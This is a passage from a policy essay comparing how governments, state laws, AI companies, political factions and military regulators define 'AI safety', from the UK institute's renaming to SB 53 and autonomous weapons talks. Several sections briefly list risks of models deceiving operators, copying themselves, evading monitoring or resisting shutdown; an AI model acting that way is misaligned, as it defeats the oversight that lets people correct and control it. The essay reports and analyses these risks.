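This is a sensible way to plan a report, but it gives the title an odd meaning, because a thoroughly documented harm becomes a weaker candidate for inclusion than one researchers can still only model. The report leaves out discrimination by software, which has a long record of evidence, but includes loss of control, for which the evidence comes largely from laboratory studies and theory. Bengio and colleagues don't apply the rule strictly, since they include AI-generated fakes while describing the evidence of harm from them as robust. The scope reflects what this group could most usefully add, not a finding that bias is no longer a safety problem.

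In a foreword to the report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used the term differently. He wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness". He also mentioned fair access to data and computing power, which is not the subject of any of the report's eight risk sections.

### The British institute drops "safety"

When Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute in 2023, the announcement, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The founding policy paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), turned this into four areas for early testing:

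- *Dual-use capabilities*: whether a model would help someone commit cybercrime, acquire weapons, or run a disinformation campaign.
- *Societal impacts*: psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.
- *System safety and security*: whether a determined user could get round the safeguards.
- *Loss of control*: whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human intervention.

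The institute's staff would study these things but not regulate them. The government said the institute would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had since taken office, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In a speech the same day, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the change matched "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing". He said its staff were scientists, and it was not for them to decide what counts as bias or discrimination. Ten days later Kyle (2025) added in a written statement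 to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name "better reflects" the team's remit and the priorities it had "always focussed on".

The last of these claims is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination as things to test for. It may still describe how the staff spent their time. In Haslanger's terms, the institute's operative concept of safety could have been narrower than its manifest one from the start. Ian Hogarth, its chair since the beginning, also said that the focus had always been on security. The argument about scientists and politicians is weaker. Deciding how much risk of a biological attack to accept in exchange for a useful research tool is also a value judgement, and nobody proposed removing biological weapons from the institute's remit for that reason.

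Bias was the subject that most clearly left the institute's remit. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through a grant competition on fairness and its work on AI assurance. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025), a trade news report, adds copyright to the subjects removed and mentions a backlash from the fact-checking charity Full Fact.

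The institute also gained a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on fraud and on the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. So when "safety" was dropped from the institute's name, protecting children became a more prominent part of its work, but only where the harm is a crime.

The British government still covers loss of control, but now classes it as a security issue. Kyle told an audience in Munich that losing oversight of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. This classification doesn't fit the engineers' distinction between safety and security, under which a system that escapes its operators' control without being attacked is a safety failure.

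Much of the old "societal impacts" programme also survived under other headings. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, and human influence, which means the use of AI to manipulate, persuade or deceive people. The institute's examples of why it set up a societal resilience team include chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm and schools struggling with tools that undermine learning. Neither is a matter of national security in any ordinary sense. The renaming dropped bias as a topic and added crime, but otherwise changed the institute's name more than its work. The institute still describes itself as a team for "AI safety and security research".

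A minister can put a risk within the institute's scope, but a company can still refuse to let the institute examine a model before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill.

### The American institute

The United States had set up its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). After the change of administration, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported at the end of May that officials planned to rename the institute but keep "safety" in its name. Days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

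Lutnick's reasons differed from Kyle's. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer be limited in this way. Yet the new centre was to lead national security testing, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

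The word "demonstrable" seems aimed at speculation about future systems, and loss of control is not among the examples. "Such as" leaves room for it, so the omission is a difference of emphasis from the British list and perhaps not a prohibition. A larger difference is that several of the centre's tasks aren't about preventing harm, so they fall outside even the broad definition of AI safety. The centre was to assess the state of international competition in AI, protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help secure American dominance of technical standards.

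On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch, as the U.S. Department of Commerce explains on its website. CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 mandate almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and the same three examples of demonstrable risk.

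The centre's work can also change while its mandate stays the same. The 2025 mandate included "malign foreign influence" from rival countries' AI systems, but in August 2026 the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained in a letter to Lutnick that the centre had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship by Chinese models (Khanna, 2026).

Some governments still use the word "safety". Australia announced a new AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after Britain dropped the word from its own institute's name. The international network that links such bodies also dropped it in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

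### What American state laws count as a catastrophe

State legislators had to be more exact than ministers because a company needs to know when it has broken the law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

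The size of the harm is not enough by itself. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

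The Act applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A *critical safety incident*, which developers must report, can be much smaller. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or loss of control of a model counts if even one person is injured as a result. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

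Legislators put a number on severity but described likelihood only in words, as "foreseeable and material". An engineering standard for brakes would also set a target failure rate. A statute needs a figure for severity, but the choice of figure is political, because nothing about AI makes 51 injuries a catastrophe and 50 something less. When New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, it set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and Illinois followed with a similar law, SB 315, in 2026.

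Most of the four concerns fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophe. If a chatbot encouraged 60 teenagers to hurt themselves in separate conversations, their injuries would not count, because they would not come from a single incident and the definition's list of model conduct does not include such encouragement. California deals with companion chatbots in a separate law. Ten thousand job losses would not count either, because they are not damage to property. Manipulation would qualify only in an extreme form, such as an unsupervised system defrauding people of more than $1 billion in one operation. The definition also exempts lawful activity by the federal government, which excludes most military use.

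### Wider rules in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, covers far more without widening the meaning of "safety". Its purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Safety is one item in that list and keeps something close to its engineering meaning. The Act bans some uses of AI and puts strict requirements on others, including software for recruitment, education, credit and policing. A company that sells biased hiring software in Europe can therefore face legal duties whether or not bias counts as a safety problem. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

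The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, covering transparency, copyright and safety. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". This term causes confusion because the International AI Safety Report uses it for harm from widespread use, whereas the Act, as the report notes, uses it for "risks of large-scale harm". If a model helped a single terrorist start an epidemic, the risk would be systemic under the Act, but the report would class it as malicious use.

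This broad law has a much narrower set of safety concerns for the most advanced models. The EU published a code of practice in 2025 to help developers comply, and its chapter on these models lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. California's list is roughly the same, except that it leaves out harmful manipulation. Although European and American rules on AI differ greatly overall, they largely agree on which dangers to test for in the largest models.

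South Korea's approach is closer to Europe's, with legal requirements for "high-impact" AI in critical sectors. China's AI Safety Governance Framework is voluntary guidance on classifying risks and responding to them. The first edition, from 2024, covered leaks of personal data, cyberattacks, discrimination, job disruption and AI that escapes human control in a single scheme. A second edition followed in 2025. The word *anquan* in the framework's title means both "safety" and "security", so "AI Security Governance Framework" would be an equally correct translation. Kyle's change of the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" would be hard to convey in Chinese, because both names would be the same.

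Having a single word for both safety and security probably makes it easier to cover a data leak and a faulty robot in one document. But it can't fully explain the breadth, because the British government's 2023 definition was just as broad, and English has separate words for the two.

### What AI companies test for

Companies draw the boundary in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches them. Bengio and colleagues compare twelve of these frameworks as they stood at the end of 2025. Most consist of if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer tightens security, restricts access and monitors use. Some go further, such as Meta's, under which the company does not release a model that reaches the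 "high" level of risk and stops development at the "critical" level.

In *Whose Safety?*, the critics Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro conclude that the frameworks converge on CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. A count of the risks that Bengio and colleagues list for each company largely supports their conclusion.

| Risk | Frameworks that name it, out of twelve |
|---|---|
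| Biological, chemical or other CBRN weapons | Eleven: all except Cohere's |
| Cyberattack or malicious software | Eleven: all except Naver's |
| Loss of control, or capabilities that could lead to it | Nine: all except Meta's, NVIDIA's and Cohere's |
| Manipulation | Three: Google's, NVIDIA's and G42's |
| Discrimination | Two: NVIDIA's and Cohere's |
| Child sexual exploitation | One: Cohere's |
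| Loss of jobs | None |

Agreement is strongest on weapons and cyberattacks. Only xAI and the South Korean company Naver list "loss of control" in those words. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon instead list AI that can do AI research or improve itself, and Microsoft lists advanced autonomy. These capabilities might lead to loss of control, but a company could also worry about them for other reasons.

NVIDIA and Cohere are the clearest exceptions. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" among its risks. Its framework scores models from 1 to 5, and a model at the top level needs a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, covers harm from "ordinary, non-malicious use", for example when a model's output leads to illegal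 discrimination or contains insecure code. It grades each risk by likelihood and severity in the setting where a customer will use the model. This approach is much closer to the engineers' idea of risk than a list of dangerous capabilities is, and it suits a company that knows fairly well who its customers are.

Silva and Oduro object that most frameworks have no threshold for racial harm. These frameworks require a developer to act when a model becomes too capable in biology, but not when it puts Black users at a disadvantage in housing or employment. NVIDIA's example shows that a company can attach an escalating review to discrimination. This weakens the possible defence that the if-then form was designed for capabilities, which a model acquires at some point, whereas bias is usually present to some degree from the start.

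A company may still address a risk that its framework leaves out. Microsoft, for instance, allows a model with a low or medium rating to be deployed if it meets the requirements of a separate Responsible AI programme. The frameworks cover the few cases in which a company says it would hold back a release or stop development. Even for these cases, Bengio and colleagues find that companies rarely state a numerical limit on risk, unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, and that outsiders have so far had few ways to check whether companies follow their frameworks.

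## How politicians, campaigners and the public use the term

Ministers and companies have to write down their definitions of "AI safety", but candidates can use the term without defining it. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared the phrase to "election integrity", which everyone claims to support but each speaker understands differently. Two years later, Americans had different harms in mind when they argued about AI in the midterm elections, in the debate over a bill to ban superintelligence, and in the debate over a company's sale of shares to the public.

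Journalists were already using the phrase in more than one way. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) carried a September story that described "AI safety" researchers as people trying to stop a superhuman machine from outsmarting humanity. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a 2023 guide to AI subcultures, says the phrase first referred to "practical problems", such as making sure that self-driving cars don't crash. This history is doubtful, because the people who named the field were thinking mainly about superintelligence. But it may be how the phrase sounded to readers who first met it in news about cars.

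### Six American factions

*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay, complained that the camps in the AI debate were arguing in "coded language". By November 2026, *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counted six camps in American politics. The table shows five of them. The sixth, which Gage calls the Pragmatists, works on the text of bills and stays out of campaigns. The worries in the last two rows come from Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, originally a talk for journalists new to the subject.

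| Faction | Who belongs to it | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety | The Public First network of campaign groups, with money from Anthropic and its staff | Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe |
| AI Populists | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, with money from tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | A few companies control AI |
| Tech Right | The Leading the Future network, with money from venture capitalists and OpenAI's president | Regulation will protect established companies and help China |
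| AI Ethics | Researchers on bias, such as Timnit Gebru | Discrimination and the exploitation of data workers, and more recently energy, water and copyright |
| MAGA Populists | Supporters of President Trump who distrust big technology companies, such as Steve Bannon | Job losses, children's safety, and threats to family and religion |

The first three factions spent heavily on the midterms through super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, tracks this money and sorts the committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". By 6 November the "pro-safety" committees had spent $44.4 million and the "pro-innovation" committees $27.9 million. Gage objects to these labels because "pro-safety" combines two factions, the AI Safety camp and the AI Populists.

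The two groups want different things. If a company proved that its most powerful model would never escape human control or help anyone build a weapon, the AI Safety faction would have much less to complain about. The populists would still object to one company owning the model because, as Gage puts it, the problem for them is "who controls AI, not the technology". Nor would the proof affect the goal of Guardrails Alliance, which told reporters that it aimed "to make AI money politically toxic".

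The AI Safety groups also avoided the word "safety" when they named their committees. Public First supported Democrats through a committee called Jobs and Democracy, and Republicans through one called Defending Our Values. Presumably its strategists thought jobs and values would win more votes than talk of catastrophe. After the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Anthropic had given $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, so "the AI industry" can only mean the companies and investors on the other side.

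According to Justen, the AI Safety camp has become less focused on extinction since ChatGPT made AI a mainstream subject, and its members' concerns now "range from child safety to job loss to engineered pandemics". He says much of the camp shares the complaint that companies are gaining enormous power without taking responsibility for the harm they cause everyone else. That is very close to the populists' position. Justen works for a journalism organisation funded by Coefficient Giving, one of the largest donors to AI safety work, so he knows the camp well but also has reason to present it as broad. If he is right, a listener can no longer tell which harm someone means just from knowing that they belong to the AI Safety camp.

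### The midterm elections

Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI in 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, lists three concerns: job losses, rising electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and the safety of children who spend more and more time with chatbots. The first two are economic harms, and the briefing uses the word "safety" only for the third, where the harm is mostly to a child's mind and development.

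The same briefing uses "safety" in a second sense. The lawyers expect the new Congress to examine companies' "safety practices", then discuss how developers test models before release and monitor them afterwards, whether businesses should host Chinese models, and how companies test for bias. They say scrutiny may extend "beyond safety" to the companies' financial ties with the Trump administration. In this passage, then, the lawyers treat bias, but not political influence, as a safety issue.

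Building and running data centres for AI can raise electricity bills even for people who never use a chatbot. A household that can't afford its heating as a result would count as an AI safety problem under the broad definition, but candidates usually presented the bills as a cost-of-living problem. Mary Peltola, the Democratic Senate candidate in Alaska, said technology companies' data centres were raising residents' bills. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

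The most detailed count of this advertising comes from Tech Oversight, a campaign group that wants tighter rules for technology companies. For *The AI Election* (2026), the group searched the captions of broadcast advertisements and the political advertising libraries of Meta and Google. It found what it calls "tech accountability" messages in 136 races for Congress or state governor between July and the end of October, from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington, though some candidates spoke about protecting children, AI's dangers in general, or the use of AI to deny people health coverage.

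These figures don't show how often candidates talked about AI safety, because the researchers weren't looking for that phrase. Their listed search terms included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance", "online safety" and "kids online". An advertisement attacking an opponent for taking Elon Musk's money could count without mentioning AI, while one about extinction could be missed if it used none of these terms or similar ones. Tech Oversight warns that it probably missed some races, since its monitoring service didn't record streaming television. The choice of terms is a bigger limitation for understanding what candidates meant by "safety", because the only listed term containing the word is "online safety", which usually refers to children and social media.

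One set of advertisements was about who should regulate AI. Curi (2026) reported in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* that Tomorrow Together was spending $4 million in four swing districts to attack Republicans who had voted in May 2025 for a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate later removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. A voter could dislike the ban because it threatened a law on companion chatbots, hiring software or catastrophic risk, and the attack would suit any of these reasons equally well. This may help explain why so many people who disagree about AI could oppose the ban together.

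Specialist journalists used the phrase more narrowly. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, described the accelerationists' opponents as "AI safety PACs". In the same issue of Transformer, they reported that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, and called this a consumer-protection case. After the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted a bill with "tough safety standards" and compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He listed strict liability for developers and a halt to data centres separately, as entirely new kinds of legislation. His use of "safety" is close to what the frontier safety frameworks cover, and much narrower than the worries in candidates' adverts.

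### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also ban any system that could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the American government.

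The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written rules to ensure "safe and secure development and deployment". The sponsors say the agency would look for dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. "Safe" here means that humans stay in control, which is the catastrophic definition. Sanders gave the same reason to the Associated Press, asking whether people want a machine that "could act independently of human control" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

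The summary doesn't mention jobs, although Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, describe both sponsors as leading voices on the left about mass job loss. Earlier in the year Casar had said that AI was going to make "millions of Americans poorer, less safe and less free". Read literally, his list treats lost wages as separate from safety, but a slogan is weak evidence of how someone defines a term. When he announced the plan for the bill, he complained that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". He was using ordinary product safety, where inspectors look for food poisoning risks, to support a law about losing control of machines.

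Even so, the bill would affect jobs. A system that can match people across a broad range of tasks could also do much of their work, so an effective ban would protect many livelihoods, whatever the sponsors' stated reason. The bill also differs from the engineering approach because it would outlaw a system for its capability, without any estimate of the risk. A supporter could reply that nobody can make such an estimate for a machine that doesn't exist yet, and that waiting for one would be reckless. Some AI company employees share the supporters' fear. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called "an existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the present course.

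### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* against the company, which makes the chatbot Claude. The statement says Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself "could concentrate power and escape human control, yet races to build it first", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). This is the organisers' own count, since Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety.

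The signatories are judging Anthropic's conduct, not its current product. They don't claim that Claude gives dangerous medical advice or is bad for children, and a company could fail their test even if its chatbot behaved better than any other on the market. The organisers charge that Anthropic promotes self-improving AI to investors while warning about it, that in February it weakened its safety framework by dropping its commitments to pause regardless of what competitors did, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

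The harms are loss of control and concentrated power. Safety researchers have often treated concentrated power as marginal, but here a leading AI safety organisation gives it equal weight. This probably helped attract signatures from people who don't believe machines will escape human control. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, signed. So did Tim Estes, chairman of Alliance for a Better Future, which Gage describes as a pro-AI group allied with Leading the Future.

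The signatories also include Roman Yampolskiy, whom some credit with the phrase "AI safety", and Émile Torres, who has traced the ideas of the AI safety movement back to eugenics. Such people could agree that Anthropic isn't safe without agreeing on what safety is. The wording is loose enough to allow this. The signatories accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which an accelerationist can take to mean rules strict enough to keep out smaller competitors, whereas the organisers' complaint is that the company wanted weaker rules.

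The AI Safety camp is also divided. Justen reports that people close to Eliezer Yudkowsky tend to see Anthropic as one more company advancing a technology that could wreak havoc, and a hypocritical one. Others, especially people around Coefficient Giving, see it as the cautious developer that can do safety research on the most advanced models and set standards for its rivals. Both groups use "safe" to mean safe from an AI catastrophe, but they disagree about whether having a careful company in the lead makes one less likely.

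### "Safety" as a cover

Some people see talk of safety as a pretext. Justen writes that accelerationists fear established companies will use it to obtain rules that only they can afford to follow, hurting start-ups and developers who publish their models openly, and that governments will use such rules to control citizens. The investor Marc Andreessen condemned "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management", among other ideas, in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Prospect quotes him as writing that people who hold these ideas embrace a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and less energy. "Trust and safety" is the usual name for the teams that remove abuse and fraud from online platforms. Critics often call these teams' work censorship, and some of that suspicion seems to have carried over to "AI safety". Commerce Secretary Lutnick's complaint about censorship in 2025 expressed a similar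 suspicion.

The charge that safety rules protect established companies is stronger for some rules than for others. A fixed cost, such as an audit, takes up a larger share of a start-up's budget than of a large company's. Federal approval before release, which Sanders and Casar want for advanced systems, could protect large companies in this way. California's law does so much less, because its heaviest duties fall only on developers with very large revenues. It is harder to establish whether anyone intends to keep out competitors, because a company that sincerely fears a catastrophe might lobby for the same clause as one that wants to eliminate its rivals.

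### What the polls measure

Gage reports that 56% of midterm voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is high for a subject that had barely featured in earlier elections, but it doesn't show why the subject mattered to voters. Someone angry about an electricity bill, someone afraid of extinction and an enthusiast who wanted more data centres would all give the same answer. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites the same figure and adds that more voters named other factors, including government corruption and the cost of living. Since electricity bills are part of the cost of living, some voters may have reported the same grievance under both headings. Hashim judges that AI didn't decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

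Tomorrow Together commissioned polls in the four districts where it was advertising. Democrats led Republicans by seven to ten percentage points on whom voters trusted to hold AI executives accountable, and voters were more concerned about attempts to block state regulation than about data centres. Curi reports broad support for making data centres cover utility costs, holding AI companies liable for harm, and protecting consumers. She gives neither the sample sizes nor the wording of the questions, and Tomorrow Together had an interest in the result. She also doesn't define "harm", so a voter could support liability while thinking of a suicide, a fraud or an epidemic.

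A question about "AI safety" would have the same defect. Imagine a poll of 1,000 people in which 600 want Congress to do more about it. Those 600 might include 300 parents thinking of chatbots, 200 office workers thinking of their jobs and 100 people thinking of extinction, or all 600 might be thinking of chatbots. The published figure would be 60% either way, but a ban on superintelligence would address the concern of 100 people in the first case and nobody in the second. Pollsters can avoid this by asking about each harm separately, though a list may suggest dangers people hadn't considered. They could also begin with an open question about what the phrase brings to mind. Neither the exit poll nor the district polls, as reported, did this, so they provide no evidence of what voters take "AI safety" to mean.

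Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found people arguing about how developers make AI, whether it is a tool or something more like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. They also note that the same technology can excite an investor and strike a parent as a threat to mental health. They studied how people make sense of AI as a whole, and their interviewees were AI professionals, so the study doesn't test what the public understands by "AI safety".

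## Military use

When people talk about AI and weapons, they may mean a terrorist who asks a chatbot how to make nerve gas, an army that lets software choose its targets, or a military system that malfunctions and hits the wrong people. Most AI safety documents prominently discuss terrorists using AI to make weapons, but many leave out armies using it to choose targets, and some explicitly exclude it.

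### Making weapons and using them

Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons is the standard example of dangerous misuse, and nearly all frontier safety frameworks cover it. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out, after testing, that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. An attacker also needs materials, and researchers find it hard to judge how much of an obstacle getting them still is.

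Military uses of AI include autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. One example would be a drone that patrols an area and attacks any vehicle matching a stored description. A decision-support system recommends targets, and a person decides whether to strike. The difference may be small in practice if that person has little time to check the recommendation. Bengio and colleagues use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny.

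The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality". The evidence that armies use AI is therefore firmer than the evidence that AI would enable a terrorist to start an epidemic, so strength of evidence can't explain why safety documents concentrate on terrorists. Politics is a likelier explanation, since many governments are buying military AI and none wants terrorists to have nerve gas.

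### Exemptions for armed forces

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company operates them. If a police force later adopts the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies. According to its preamble, public international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

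The United Nations similarly excluded military uses when it set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits the panel's work to "the non-military domain". The panel's 40 members published their first findings in July 2026, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). They say this limit is why they don't address military applications or lethal autonomous weapons.

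They also apply the limit to chemical and biological weapons. The panel lists malicious use by non-state groups as a gap in the evidence. Studies show that AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs, but the extent of the risk is poorly understood. The panel's mandate excludes malicious use that concerns the military domain. It could study a cult's use of a chatbot to design a pathogen, but not an army laboratory's use of the same chatbot to design the same pathogen.

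A separate UN General Assembly resolution covers only military AI, from the earliest design stage to decommissioning. This division between military and civilian AI suits software written for a missile better than it suits a general-purpose model, which a company may develop for office workers and then sell to a defence ministry.

There are practical reasons to keep military AI separate from other AI safety work. Arms control has its own diplomats and treaties, and governments might never have agreed to a scientific panel that could examine their armies. But the separation leaves a gap, because neither the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, nor the 2026 report of the UN panel he co-chairs has a section on how armed forces use AI.

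### A weapon that works as intended

Suppose a drone, working as designed, correctly identifies an enemy tank and destroys it, killing the three soldiers inside and hurting nobody else. Whether the drone is safe depends on whose safety counts, and that differs between defence safety engineering, humanitarian law and the broad definition of AI safety.

| Who might be harmed | Defence safety engineering | Humanitarian law | Broad definition |
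|---|---|---|---|
| The drone's own operators | A central concern: the drone must not explode in storage or turn on its own side | Not the main concern | Harm to them counts |
| Civilians near the tank | Harm to them is a hazard to remove or reduce | Attackers must not target them or cause them excessive incidental harm | Harm to them counts |
| The tank's crew | Their deaths are the weapon's purpose | They are lawful targets unless they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight | Harm to them counts |

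The main American standard for military system safety, MIL-STD-882, calls for "eliminating hazards, where possible" and minimising the risks that remain. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, quote this wording and say that safety work typically protects human lives, the environment "or even military assets". The drone has done well by this standard, under which a shell is safe if it can fall off a lorry without exploding, however deadly it is when fired.

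Heidy Khlaaf's earlier paper, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complicates this answer by saying that safety must centre on the lack of harm to others, including harm that arises from "the intent itself". Read literally, that would make every weapon unsafe, since weapons are intended to harm. Khlaaf and West repeat the point in one passage of their 2025 paper, but in another they say that safety-critical risks concern failures and harm in the attempt to meet a system's intent, "and not the intent itself". They also describe military testing as a way to prevent casualties while "maximizing the destruction of intended adversaries" within the law. On the most charitable reading, safety covers the side effects of a weapon that works, such as a blast that reaches a nearby school, and humanitarian law governs the killing of lawful targets.

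Humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers. It forbids attacks on civilians, and attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An attack that endangers two bystanders might be lawful if the target is an ammunition depot but unlawful if it is one sentry. This weighing of harm against advantage resembles the engineers' idea of tolerable risk, except that the bystanders don't benefit from the attack and have no say in it.

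Under the broad definition, the deaths of the tank crew are harm from AI, so a campaign to ban such drones is AI safety work. A project to make the drones more accurate also qualifies if its aim is to spare civilians. The people working on these two efforts might be bitter opponents, and the definition wouldn't settle their dispute, because it covers work on reducing harm but includes no standard for when harm is justified.

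### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed a joint call for binding rules on autonomous weapons. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quotes them as saying that the risks "have intensified". They wanted to prohibit weapons whose effects the operator can't predict and weapons that deliberately target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Engineers could answer the first objection by building more predictable weapons, but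 that wouldn't resolve the objection to weapons that target people, which an ICRC expert says reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". A predictable drone that attacks only tanks might escape both bans, but one that recognises and shoots individual soldiers would still be prohibited.

A group of government experts spent three years preparing for a decision. Its task, according to a United Nations (2025) document, was to draft elements of an international instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be binding. A United Nations transcript records the chair telling a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

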